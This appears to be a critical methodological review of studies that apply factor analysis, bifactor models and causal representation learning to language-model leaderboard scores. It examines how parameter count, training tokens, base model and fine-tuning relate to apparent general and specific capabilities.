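Kearns interprets the three large factors of the structured model as capabilities that appear at different model sizes. The first rises earliest and has its highest loadings on simple tasks, such as counting objects, working out dates and reading a table of penguins. The second rises later and has its highest loadings on tasks that seem to need a sense of meaning, such as detecting sarcasm or judging what caused an event. The third appears mostly in the largest models and has high loadings on Temporal sequences (working out when a person was free during the day) and Tracking shuffled objects.

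Difficulty factors would also look like a sequence from easy to hard, and the worked example produced one from tests that depended only on size. Kearns does not discuss this possibility, although his data would allow McDonald's check of whether the loadings follow the average scores.

The transformation should have prevented this problem, since straightening the curves removed the second component in the worked example. But here, a single dominant factor became two large ones and a smaller third after the transformation. The curves may have obscured real differences between abilities, or the transformation may have created some of the new structure.

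Scores close to the guessing rate are the most likely to cause problems. On a task with 250 questions and two options each, a model that guesses will average 125 correct answers and score below that about half the time. When it does, the transformation requires the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. Eight of the 19 tasks have only two options, and the leaderboard includes many small models. Kearns does not explain how he handled scores at or below the guessing rate, or scores of 100%, for which the transformed value would be infinite.

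Scores just above the guessing rate cause a milder form of the problem. Going from 126 to 130 correct answers raises the transformed score by 1.64, while going from 150 to 154 raises it by 0.19. Four lucky guesses therefore count almost nine times as much near the bottom of the scale. On hard tasks, many weak models will have very low transformed scores, and they will be mostly the same models on every task of similar difficulty, which is enough to produce a difficulty factor.

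Tracking shuffled objects, one of the tasks that define the third factor, has equal numbers of questions about three, five and seven objects, and each question has as many answer options as objects. A language model that guesses will therefore get about 23% right. Kearns lists the task as having seven options, which implies a guessing rate of 14%. If he used that figure, the transformation gave some credit for guessing on this task and on Logical deduction, which has the same design.

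There is some evidence for his interpretation. The second factor's tasks share more than difficulty, since Snarks, Ruin names and Causal judgement all depend on how people use and understand language. Kearns also looked at Geometric shapes, a task he had left out of one analysis, in which the language model must name the shape drawn by a piece of code. He thought it would need both formula parsing and common-sense understanding, and it had similar loadings on the first two factors, as expected.

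A Rasch analysis could test whether the three factors are levels of difficulty. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* recommends this method because it builds one latent variable that covers all levels of difficulty. If one such variable fitted the individual answers about as well as the three factors do, the factors would probably be levels of difficulty. Kearns recommends a confirmatory analysis as the next step.

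### Predicting tasks that were left out

The second experiment compared the structured capabilities model with the principal components used in observational scaling laws. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18. He then fit a linear regression from abilities to scores on the missing task, using the 80% of language models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. For comparison, he also predicted the scores from log size alone.

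The table gives mean squared errors in units of the transformed scores. The last column leaves out one unusual task.

| Predictor | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% | Error on the top 20%, without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Log size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 | 2.35 |

On the top 20%, the structured model's average error was about a fifth lower than that of the principal components, and it was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. But about 70% of the total difference came from Temporal sequences, where the error was 5.879 for the structured model and 10.087 for the principal components. Without that task, the structured model's average error was about 10% lower.

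Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.637. That figure matches a t-test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Since both methods predicted the same 19 tasks, a paired test is more appropriate. It gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence of a difference. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 12 of the 19 tasks about 36% of the time.

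The comparison was also uneven. Following Ruan and colleagues' procedure, Kearns estimated the factors from transformed scores but the principal components from raw scores, then used both to predict transformed scores. Raw scores flatten out near 100%, so they are least informative about the strongest language models, which were the ones in the test. Only the structured model used parameter counts. Any of these differences could explain a 10% advantage. Kearns could have separated their effects by also testing principal components of transformed scores and factors estimated without size.

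The comparison with size alone is much clearer. The principal components had a lower error than log size on all 19 tasks, and their average error was 59% lower. Leaving out Temporal sequences hardly changes this figure. In World A, size predicted a new test better than the other tests did. These data show the reverse, so the components must contain much information that parameter count does not.

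This is strong evidence against the claim that the first component is just a proxy for size. Kearns used five components, so the extra information could have come from the other four. But for Geometric shapes, the one case he describes in detail, he reports that only the first component had a meaningful relationship with scores on the missing task. Its R² with log size was 0.528, yet the components' error on the top 20% was 0.467, compared with 1.277 for size.

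The same comparison supports adding z to the printed equation. The abilities in the structured model predicted the missing tasks better than log size did, which could not have happened if the abilities were only multiples of log size.

The extra information may not carry over to very different tests. All 19 tasks come from one benchmark and share a multiple-choice format, so a language model that handles the format well will gain on all of them. Kearns lists this as a limitation and notes that the results may not apply to open-ended questions. He adds that the tasks are quite artificial and that none measures safety.

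## Separating size from other influences on a leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard as Kearns and also found a strong general factor that rises with model size. Kearns regards such a factor as a proxy for parameter count, but Hardy and colleagues treat it as a real ability that larger models have more of. They try to separate the effect of size from the effects of tuning and of who submitted the model.

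Their data include almost 88 million answers to individual questions, from more than 4,200 leaderboard entries. The questions come from six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH, IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories).

### Why 4,000 entries are not 4,000 cases

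Many of the leaderboard's entries are fine-tunes or merges of a few base models. A fine-tune usually has the same parameter count as its base model and similar scores, so a hundred fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B put a hundred points in nearly the same place on a graph of scores against size. Merges, which combine the weights of existing models, also add little new information. An analysis that counts every entry as a separate case will overstate its precision and give the most popular base models too much influence on the result.

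If n entries fall into groups of m, and entries in the same group correlate at ρ, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent entries. Hardy and colleagues sort 4,281 entries of known size into 119 architecture groups, or about 36 per group. If ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to only about 230 independent entries.

The study has three steps, and only the second and third allow for this grouping.

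### Step one: six possible structures

The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor analysis. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted six confirmatory factor models to the answers, and repeated this 400 times with new samples.

| Structure | CFI | CFI with questions shuffled between benchmarks | Accuracy on held-out answers (AUC) |
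|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

(AUC is the chance that the factor model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.)

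In the bifactor model, every question depends directly on a general factor g and on a specific factor f for its own benchmark:

y = λ_g·g + λ_f·f + e

Here y is a language model's underlying tendency to answer the question correctly, and the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose every question loads 0.7 on g and 0.4 on its specific factor. Two questions from different benchmarks then correlate at 0.7² = 0.49, and two from the same benchmark at 0.49 + 0.4² = 0.65. A specific factor therefore contains only what the questions in one benchmark share beyond g.

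The first row of the table shows that a set of uncorrelated abilities cannot explain the data. Adding correlations between the specific factors gave the best fit, but Hardy and colleagues chose the plain bifactor model because it is simpler and predicted held-out answers much better. None of the six statistical models reaches a CFI of 0.90, the minimum that Kearns cites, although Hardy and colleagues argue that such cutoffs are unsuitable for a sample this large.

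Part of the bifactor model's advantage comes from its flexibility. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture, the bifactor model still had a higher CFI than a single general factor. But nearly all of its advantage in RMSEA, which penalizes complexity more, depended on the real benchmarks. The RMSEA was 0.059 for the single factor, 0.049 for the bifactor model and 0.058 for the bifactor model with shuffled questions.

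Including many models derived from the same base models could also lead an analysis to favour a bifactor structure. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher show that when data come from people in groups, such as students in schools, an analysis that ignores the groups can find a bifactor structure where none exists, typically with inflated loadings on the general factor. Among language models, each base model and its fine-tunes could form such a group. If base models differed mainly in overall quality, while fine-tunes of one base model differed in several separate skills, a pooled analysis might mix the two patterns into one general factor and several specific ones. Drawing new samples of questions doesn't help, because the same related models answer every sample.

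### Step two: where differences in scores come from

The second step uses benchmark scores instead of single answers. Hardy and colleagues sort the scores in four ways: by architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment, which covers the type of tuning and similar choices. They write each score as

s = μ + βx + Σ(u + vx) + ε

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions. Each group, and each combination of groups, has its own u, which raises or lowers its scores, and its own v, which makes its scores rise faster or more slowly with size. Fine-tunes with the same architecture share these terms, so the analysis no longer treats them as unrelated.

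Before size is added to the statistical model, benchmarks account for 43% of the variance because some are harder than others. Contributors account for about 9%, architecture for 4% and deployment for 2%. Combinations of these and unexplained variation make up the rest. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't affect how language models rank on it, and if the variance due to difficulty is excluded, contributors account for about 15% of the remainder.

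Hardy and colleagues define a "contributor" by the account that submitted the model and by whether the model and its base model are still available, so a contributor doesn't correspond exactly to a person or company. They think the differences between contributors reflect training data, computing resources and tuning methods that the leaderboard doesn't record. Contributors may also differ in which base models they start from.

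The average slope β is about 11 points on a 100-point scale for a tenfold increase in size, judging by the published variances. But the slopes of different groups vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Hardy and colleagues express this as a reliability:

β² / (β² + total variance of the v terms) = 0.53

If the slopes were normally distributed, scores would fall as size increases in about one in seven combinations of benchmark, architecture, contributor and deployment. Differences between benchmarks account for the largest share of the variation in slopes, at 30%.

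In published estimates, the average slope for model size accounts for 13.5% of the variance, or 26% with benchmark difficulty removed. Both figures are slightly too high because the formulas leave the varying slopes out of the total. The 26% is close to the 31% estimated for Kearns's tasks in the previous section.

The third answer, 40%, includes the varying slopes but is misleading, because the formula measures the effect of each group's slope from x = 0, a model with 1 billion parameters. If every model had 6.6 billion parameters, about the typical size that the published figures imply, groups with steeper slopes would still have higher scores, and the formula would count this as variance linked to size. Without this variance, the share is about 18% (our calculation).

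### Step three: regressing abilities on size

In the last step, Hardy and colleagues fit the bifactor model together with a regression that predicts each factor from log size, type of tuning and contributor. The combined model works on the same principle as the structured capabilities model but has an explicit general factor and more predictors. They repeated the fit on 500 samples of questions.

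| Factor | Slope for log size | Reliability of the slope | Standard deviation of the slope between question samples (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

A tenfold increase in size raises the general factor by 1.05. This is a large effect, since the part of the factor that the predictors don't explain has, by convention, a standard deviation of 1. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in many subjects, rise with size by more than the general factor predicts. The other specific factors hardly change with size.

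Tuning matters far more than size for some factors. Using a chat template, which marks who is speaking in a conversation, is associated with scores 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly harm the looser reasoning that MuSR tests.

The reliabilities of 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw scores measure different things, and Hardy and colleagues warn that they are not directly interchangeable. The 0.53 reflects how much the slope varies between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning, while the 0.97 reflects how much it varies between samples of questions. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that factor analysis turned an unreliable scaling law into a reliable one. The published code doesn't allow the slope to differ between contributors, so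 the 0.97 can't show that size has the same effect for all of them.

A slope near zero will have a low reliability in the table even if it hardly varies between samples. This is because reliability here is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and the variance between samples. The slope for BIG-Bench Hard, for example, is almost as consistent between samples as the slope for the general factor. The slope for MMLU-Pro varies the most, so the extra benefit of size for knowledge depends heavily on which questions are in the sample.

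The regression only partly accounts for related entries. It has a term for each contributor but none for the architecture or base model, so it treats two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B from different accounts as independent. The estimated effect of size is therefore much less certain than it would be if all the entries were independent.

### Does reasoning stop improving with size?

Hardy and colleagues describe GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard as tests of complex reasoning. The specific factors for these two benchmarks have slopes close to zero, so they write that simply making models larger brings diminishing returns for these skills.

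This conclusion treats a specific factor as if it were the whole skill. Take a BIG-Bench Hard question with the loadings used above, 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on the specific one. A tenfold increase in size changes a model's tendency to answer it correctly by

0.7 × 1.05 + 0.4 × (−0.05) = 0.715

Larger models therefore do much better on BIG-Bench Hard. The near-zero slope means only that they improve about as much as their general factor predicts. Elsewhere in the paper, Hardy and colleagues attribute improvements on BIG-Bench Hard to the general factor.

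The specific factors are also hard to measure. On held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, while those for BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro had reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.29. The dissertation *Hierarchically structured factor models* argues that psychologists should expect weak specific factors from bifactor models, given how they typically design their tests. The average score on GPQA is 30%, and guessing would give 25%, so the scores reflect little ability for size to affect. Whether GPQA tests reasoning is also debatable, since Hardy and colleagues themselves say it was designed to probe deep, specialised knowledge.

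A more basic difficulty is deciding how much of the size effect to attribute to each factor. Suppose that every question has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its specific factor, and that a tenfold increase in size raises performance on every question by 0.735. Size might improve only the general ability, with a slope of 1.05 (0.7 × 1.05 = 0.735). Or it might improve only the six separate skills, each with a slope of 1.84 (0.4 × 1.84 ≈ 0.735). Both versions predict the same answers from models of every size, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

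Real questions have different loadings, so the versions can be told apart. If the questions that improve most with size have high loadings on the general factor, the regression can assign the effect to that factor. When the loadings are similar, however, the estimates depend on small differences. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* (Eid, Krumm and colleagues, 2018) describes related problems in relating general and specific factors to an outside variable. According to *Explaining General and Specific Factors in Longitudinal, Multimethod, and Bifactor Models*, regressing the factors directly on a predictor, as Hardy and colleagues do, often leads to a misspecified model and biased estimates.

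The slope of the general factor varied little between samples of questions, which suggests that the versions were usually distinguishable in the regression. Even so, the slopes of the specific factors are much too weak as evidence about separate skills to support the claim that reasoning stagnates.

### Factor scores that already contain size

The regression also affects the scores that individual models receive. Each score is roughly a weighted average:

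score = w × (estimate from the answers) + (1 − w) × (prediction from size, tuning and contributor)

The weight w is higher when the answers measure the factor more reliably. This is a sensible way to estimate an uncertain quantity, but it ties the scores to size. Suppose two models give identical answers and differ only in size, with one ten times larger. Taking the published reliability of 0.85 as a rough value for w, the larger model's general factor score will be 0.15 × 1.05 = 0.16 higher. On the MMLU-Pro factor, where w is about 0.29, the gap is 0.71 × 0.52 = 0.37.

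The software estimates the slopes and the factors together, so the slopes in the table do not come from these scores. But graphs of the scores against size will show models closer to the trend than they are, especially for the specific factors.

Hardy and colleagues compare such graphs with and without the regression. The general factor rises more steeply with size when the regression is included, and they conclude that differences in tuning and contributor had hidden part of the effect of size. Some of this steepening would occur even if those differences had hidden nothing, because without the regression the method pulls uncertain scores towards the average of all models, which flattens the slope by about 15% if w is 0.85. Including the regression removes this flattening, since the method then pulls uncertain scores towards the value expected for each model's size.

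They also compare the leaderboard's ranking with a ranking by these general factor scores. The two have a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stays there, while a random reshuffle of the top tenth would leave about four. The two rankings therefore hardly agree on which of the strong models are strongest.

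Hardy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the top positions depend heavily on noise. It could also result from what the general factor leaves out. For example, IFEval makes up a sixth of the leaderboard total, so a language model that is unusually good at following instructions ranks higher. The bifactor model assigns most of that advantage to the IFEval factor, so the language model drops in the new ranking even if its skill is real. The new ranking doesn't correct for size either. The regression uses size to predict the general factor but never subtracts its effect, so large models keep their advantage.

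### The general factor as a real ability

Hardy and colleagues write that increasing model size "robustly improves general cross-domain capability". They also describe the general factor as real and stable, because it appears in every sample of questions. But a factor that reflected only size would be just as stable across samples, and the same applies to Ilić's separate sets of tests.

The effects of tuning are better evidence that the general factor reflects more than size. At the same parameter count, merges score 0.86 higher on it than models whose developers continued their pretraining on new text. A 6.6-fold increase in size would produce the same difference. Some of that gap may come from selection, since people who make merges can try many combinations and submit the best.

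Size may also account for less of the general factor than its steep slope suggests. The published variances imply that log size has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it adds (1.05 × 0.5)² = 0.28 to the factor's variance. If the unexplained part has a variance of 1, size accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. That is less than the 47% it accounts for in Kearns's dominant factor, though the two analyses use different benchmarks and this one also controls for tuning and contributor.

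None of this shows that the rest of the factor is one ability. The regression assumes that size affects the answers through the factors, as in the single-ability reading of World B, without testing for a direct effect of size. The specific factors provide a partial check. If size helped with some benchmarks much more than their loadings on the general factor predict, as it did with the fifth test in World B, their specific factors would have steep slopes. Only the MMLU-Pro factor has a steep slope. The other five are consistent with size improving a general ability, but also with several separate influences that happen to help with each benchmark in the same proportions.

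Hardy and colleagues say that their estimates don't support causal claims and that the meaning of the general factor depends on the questions in the benchmarks. They add that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they also do so for language models.

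## Base model and training data as rival explanations

Parameter count rarely changes on its own. A developer who trains a larger model often uses more text as well, and a later model may also have a better mixture of data. These choices all shape the base model, the pretrained model that others fine-tune. Other differences between base models may therefore account for much of the strength of a factor that correlates with parameter count. Researchers can check this by comparing only models with the same base or by estimating separate effects for size and training data.

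### Fine-tunes that all have the same size

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the same leaderboard as Kearns and Hardy and colleagues. They inferred the base model for 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 entries from names, architectures and parameter counts. Their main dataset has more than 1,500 models with scores on the six benchmarks.

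Fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B all have about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain why some score higher than others. Jin and colleagues ran a separate PCA on the fine-tunes of each of the eight most common base models.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | First component's share | Distance from Llama 3.1 8B's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 78% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 75% | 0.01 |
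| Qwen2 7B | 7 | 87% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 75% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 | 63% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 91% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 71% | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 66% | 0.34 |

Across the whole leaderboard, the first component explains 76% of the variance. Holding model size constant hardly weakened it, which looks like strong evidence that the general factor reflects more than size.

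But these shares depend on the scale of the scores. Jin and colleagues think their components give less weight to GPQA and MuSR because scores on those benchmarks are low, which implies that they did not rescale the benchmarks. Without rescaling, the benchmark with the widest spread will dominate the first component. Suppose IFEval has a standard deviation of 20 points, the other five benchmarks have 5 each, and no two benchmarks correlate. The first component would be IFEval, and its share would be 400/(400 + 5 × 25), or 76%. So a large share in their analysis doesn't prove that the benchmarks have anything in common.

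The last column of the table measures how far apart the three leading components of two groups are, with 0 meaning that both groups vary in the same directions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, but their fine-tunes vary in very different ways. Fine-tunes of Qwen2 72B, a model nine times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, are only 0.02 away from Llama's fine-tunes. The pattern of variation depends on the base model, and parameter count poorly predicts which base models will be alike.

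Jin and colleagues also grouped models by size and number of training tokens. Small models trained on a lot of text differed from the other three groups, which looked alike. That similarity was a coincidence, since those three groups mixed base models with quite different patterns, such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are 0.35 apart.

Knowing the base model also helps predict scores. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three benchmarks for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B, then predicted them from either the whole leaderboard or only the other fine-tunes of that model. Averaged over all 20 choices of three benchmarks, the error was 13.7 points with the whole leaderboard and 9.5 with the much smaller group.

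### What a shared base model holds constant

Fine-tunes of one base model share its parameter count, training tokens, architecture and pretraining data, including any test questions that leaked into that data. Comparing them removes the effect of size without assuming the shape of the curve relating size to scores. Partial correlations required that assumption, which was their weakness in the worked example. However, the comparison can't show how much size matters relative to pretraining data, because neither varies within the group.

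Fine-tuning still varies because people use different data and methods, and some are better at it than others (Hardy and colleagues found larger differences between contributors than between architectures). Some fine-tuned models have a lower average score than their base model. When Jin and colleagues removed these, the variation in BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro scores shrank considerably. Much of the "general" variation among models of equal size therefore came from damage caused by fine-tuning. Such damage lowers many scores at once, as poor data quality does in World B, but few people would call the absence of damage general ability.

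### A causal order among three abilities

Jin and colleagues wanted to know whether some abilities cause others. They assumed that, among the fine-tunes of one base model, three abilities arise in order:

z₁ = σ₁ε₁

z₂ = a·z₁ + σ₂ε₂

z₃ = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + σ₃ε₃

x = Gz

Each ε is an independent influence, such as a particular kind of fine-tuning, and σ is its strength. The numbers a, b and c measure how strongly one ability affects the next. They can differ between base models, but G, which turns abilities into benchmark scores, must be the same for all base models.

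Ordinary factor analysis can't find such an order, because rotated factors fit the correlations equally well. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by using independent component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of scores that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. These sums are unique if the influences do not follow a normal distribution.

The algorithm analyzes each base model separately and compares the results. Since nothing else affects z₁, its influence ε₁ should correspond to the same mixture of benchmarks for every base model. The mixture for ε₂ can also contain some of z₁, in an amount that varies by base model, but the rest of the mixture should not vary. The same reasoning applies to ε₃. The algorithm tries every way of matching up the influences and keeps the one closest to this pattern.

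If the assumptions hold exactly, the method needs at least as many base models as abilities, and the strengths of the causal links must differ enough from one base model to another. Even then, it can't distinguish an ability from a mixture of that ability and earlier ones. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that aligned best with individual benchmarks.

The resulting order is general problem solving (mainly BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro), then instruction following (IFEval), then advanced mathematics (MATH). For Llama 3 8B, a is 2.76 and c is 0.27. The influences are nearly independent: on average, at most about 4% of the variance of each comes from the others.

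This good fit applies to only four base models: the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Jin and colleagues started with eight, but excluded three because their patterns were too different and dropped Qwen2 7B because the fit was better without it. They say their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four.

### Does instruction following improve mathematics?

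The second ability combines instruction following with mathematics. Its formula gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77. The third ability is almost exactly the MATH score, so part of the link between the two abilities arises because both include MATH. There is still some support for the instruction-following label, since IFEval and the first ability together account for about 90% of the variance in the second.

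As a better test, Jin and colleagues ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned several base models on the roughly 500 prompts in IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4. The last column gives the rise in MATH scores implied by the published causal links and the rise in the second ability.

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after | Implied rise in MATH (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
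| Llama 3 8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | 12 points |

MATH scores rose for both Qwen models, but by less than half the implied amount, and did not rise for Llama. Gemma 2 9B, which was not one of the four, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost one on MATH. The experiment gives some support to a weak version of the causal link for Qwen models. Training on a test's own prompts may also raise the score on that test more than it improves general instruction following, which could explain why MATH scores rose so little.

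The leaderboard's instruction-tuned models improved more. Those built on Qwen2.5 14B, excluding models specialised for mathematics, average 55% on MATH, compared with 29% for the base model. But their training may still have included some mathematics, so these gains don't measure the effect of instruction following alone.

Another objection is that if people choose Qwen models for mathematics projects because Qwen does well at mathematics, Qwen's fine-tunes will differ from Llama's for reasons unrelated to how abilities affect each other. Jin and colleagues raise this problem for their estimates of the average effect of fine-tuning and say it is hard to rule out.

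They reply to a similar concern about the causal graph in a blog post with the same title as the paper (2025), citing a repeat of the analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The link from instruction following to mathematics appeared again, but the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. This only partly answers the objection, because the new models come from the same two developers and people may choose between them for the same reasons.

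The way the leaderboard reports scores may matter too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a different and less interpretable factor structure after correcting the same leaderboard's scores for guessing. The correction could also change a causal graph built from these scores.

The first ability is the one most relevant to size. Jin and colleagues believe that pretraining compute largely determines it, since an S-shaped curve in log compute explains 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores but only 36% in IFEval scores. That comparison is between base models, but they identified the ability from fine-tunes of the same base model, which all share the same pretraining compute. The differences between base models may have little to do with the differences among fine-tunes.

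Compute may predict a model's potential after fine-tuning better than its performance before it. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), pretrained models' scores often don't rise steadily with compute across families, but the highest scores reached after further training rise with it much more consistently. Compute combines parameters with training tokens, so neither result shows which of the two is responsible.

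### When size and training tokens rise together

Return to the four invented tests, and let t be the logarithm of the number of training tokens. In World C, larger models also tend to have more training text, so s and t correlate at 0.8. Both affect every test:

x_i = 0.3s + 0.5t + 0.65e_i

Each test's correlation with size is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, the same as in World A. But only 0.3 of it is due to size. The other 0.4 is due to training tokens and appears only because larger models were trained on more of them.

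Any two tests correlate at 0.3² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. The first component explains about 69% of the variance and correlates slightly more strongly with token count (0.89) than with size (0.85). An analyst who had parameter counts but no token counts would probably call it a size factor.

After controlling for size, the partial correlation between two tests is (0.58 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.18. A second mistake would be to interpret this as a general ability beyond size. The correlation comes entirely from the part of the token effect that size does not predict, and it falls to zero when the analyst controls for both size and tokens.

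The effects of size and training data can be even harder to separate in real model families. Google trained the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, so the correlation between log size and log tokens is 0.98. If a developer follows a well-known rule for using compute efficiently and keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the correlation is exactly 1, and no analysis of that family can separate the effects of size and data.

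### Separate effects for size and data

Cai and colleagues try to separate them by combining many families. Their dataset has 285 models from 170 families, with scores on 12 benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each skill θ, they use the same equation as Maia Polo and colleagues:

θ = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

Here s is the parameter count and t is the number of training tokens, not their logarithms, and α is the family's own level of that skill. The expected score on a benchmark follows the usual S-shaped curve, as a function of a weighted sum of the skills instead of log size.

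Cai and colleagues chose four skills because the Akaike information criterion (AIC) fell sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four. They linked each skill to a benchmark.

| Skill, named by its benchmark | Size, β₁ (standard error) | Tokens, β₂ (standard error) | Interaction, β₃ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| IFEval | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.03) |
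| HellaSwag | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.05) |

The unit is the standard deviation of α, the typical difference between families. Judging by other results in the paper, the logarithms are natural, with parameters in billions and tokens in trillions. If so, doubling the size of a model trained on 1 trillion tokens adds 0.30 to its mathematical skill, and doubling the tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model adds 0.54. For HellaSwag, size has the larger effect, adding 0.58 compared with 0.27 for tokens.

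Cai and colleagues conclude that mathematics depends more on data, while HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard depend more on size. The standard errors support this for mathematics and HellaSwag. For BIG-Bench Hard, the two coefficients differ by 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also describe instruction following as only weakly related to size and data. That is true of small models with little training text, but IFEval has the largest interaction between the two, so at 15 trillion tokens its coefficient for size rises to 0.19 + 0.15 × log 15, or about 0.6, close to that of BIG-Bench Hard.

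These coefficients suggest that a factor analysis could easily miss the difference between skills. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models, the equation predicts a rise of 2.8 in mathematics and 2.6 in HellaSwag's skill, so the two skills seem to grow at almost the same rate when only parameter counts are considered. Training tokens account for 1.4 of the rise in mathematics but only 0.7 of the rise in HellaSwag's skill. The two skills would separate more clearly in a sample that included small models trained on a great deal of text.

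The skills are still related after controlling for both model size and training tokens. A family's level in BIG-Bench Hard correlates at more than 0.5 with its levels in mathematics and in HellaSwag. If the equation describes the effects of parameter count and the amount of training text correctly, something else causes these correlations.

### What the data coefficient may include

The equation treats a family's α as unrelated to its size and training tokens, which is doubtful. Developers often train every model in a family on the same amount of text, so the estimate for tokens must rely heavily on comparisons between families. Newer families tend to have more training text, but they may also have better text, more mathematics in it and improved training methods. If the equation can't separate these effects, its estimate for tokens will include some of them. The large coefficient for mathematics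 could therefore reflect the content of the training text as well as its amount.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of families implies. With 285 models in 170 families, the average family has fewer than two members. Cai and colleagues count an instruction-tuned model and its base as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict, but both went through the same pretraining. They suggest that later work let the slopes differ between families and include the mixture of training data.

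The equation predicts new scores well. For ten larger models left out of the fit, nearly all the observed scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. But its linear form limits its use for deciding how to allocate compute. The equation implies that, with 4 × 10²¹ operations, the best model for mathematics would have 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion training tokens. Both numbers are within the range of the data, but it is hard to believe that so small a model would be the best choice for competition mathematics.

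Other evidence suggests that the content of training data matters. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) analysed 92 pretrained models and predicted benchmark scores 3% to 28% better, in relative terms, by using other design choices as well as model size and token count. Models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful, and performance on language tasks traded off against performance on coding tasks when code made up about 15% to 25% of the data.

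Training data can produce a broad factor across skills as well as differences between them. Jin and colleagues found that scores on most of the 57 subjects in MMLU correlate highly, even when the subjects seem unrelated. They think this is probably because larger datasets contain more material on every subject, which would raise all the scores together even if knowing one subject didn't help with another.

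## Recent models whose size is hidden or hard to define

Cai and colleagues could estimate separate effects for size and training data because they knew both numbers for every model. Outsiders usually know neither number for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Trott, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) that most providers of closed models don't disclose a model's size, how much text it was trained on, or whether it was instruction-tuned. Dai and Fan tested 205 models in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026) but had public parameter counts for only 103. Maimon and colleagues say the sizes of the proprietary models in their factor analysis are largely undisclosed.

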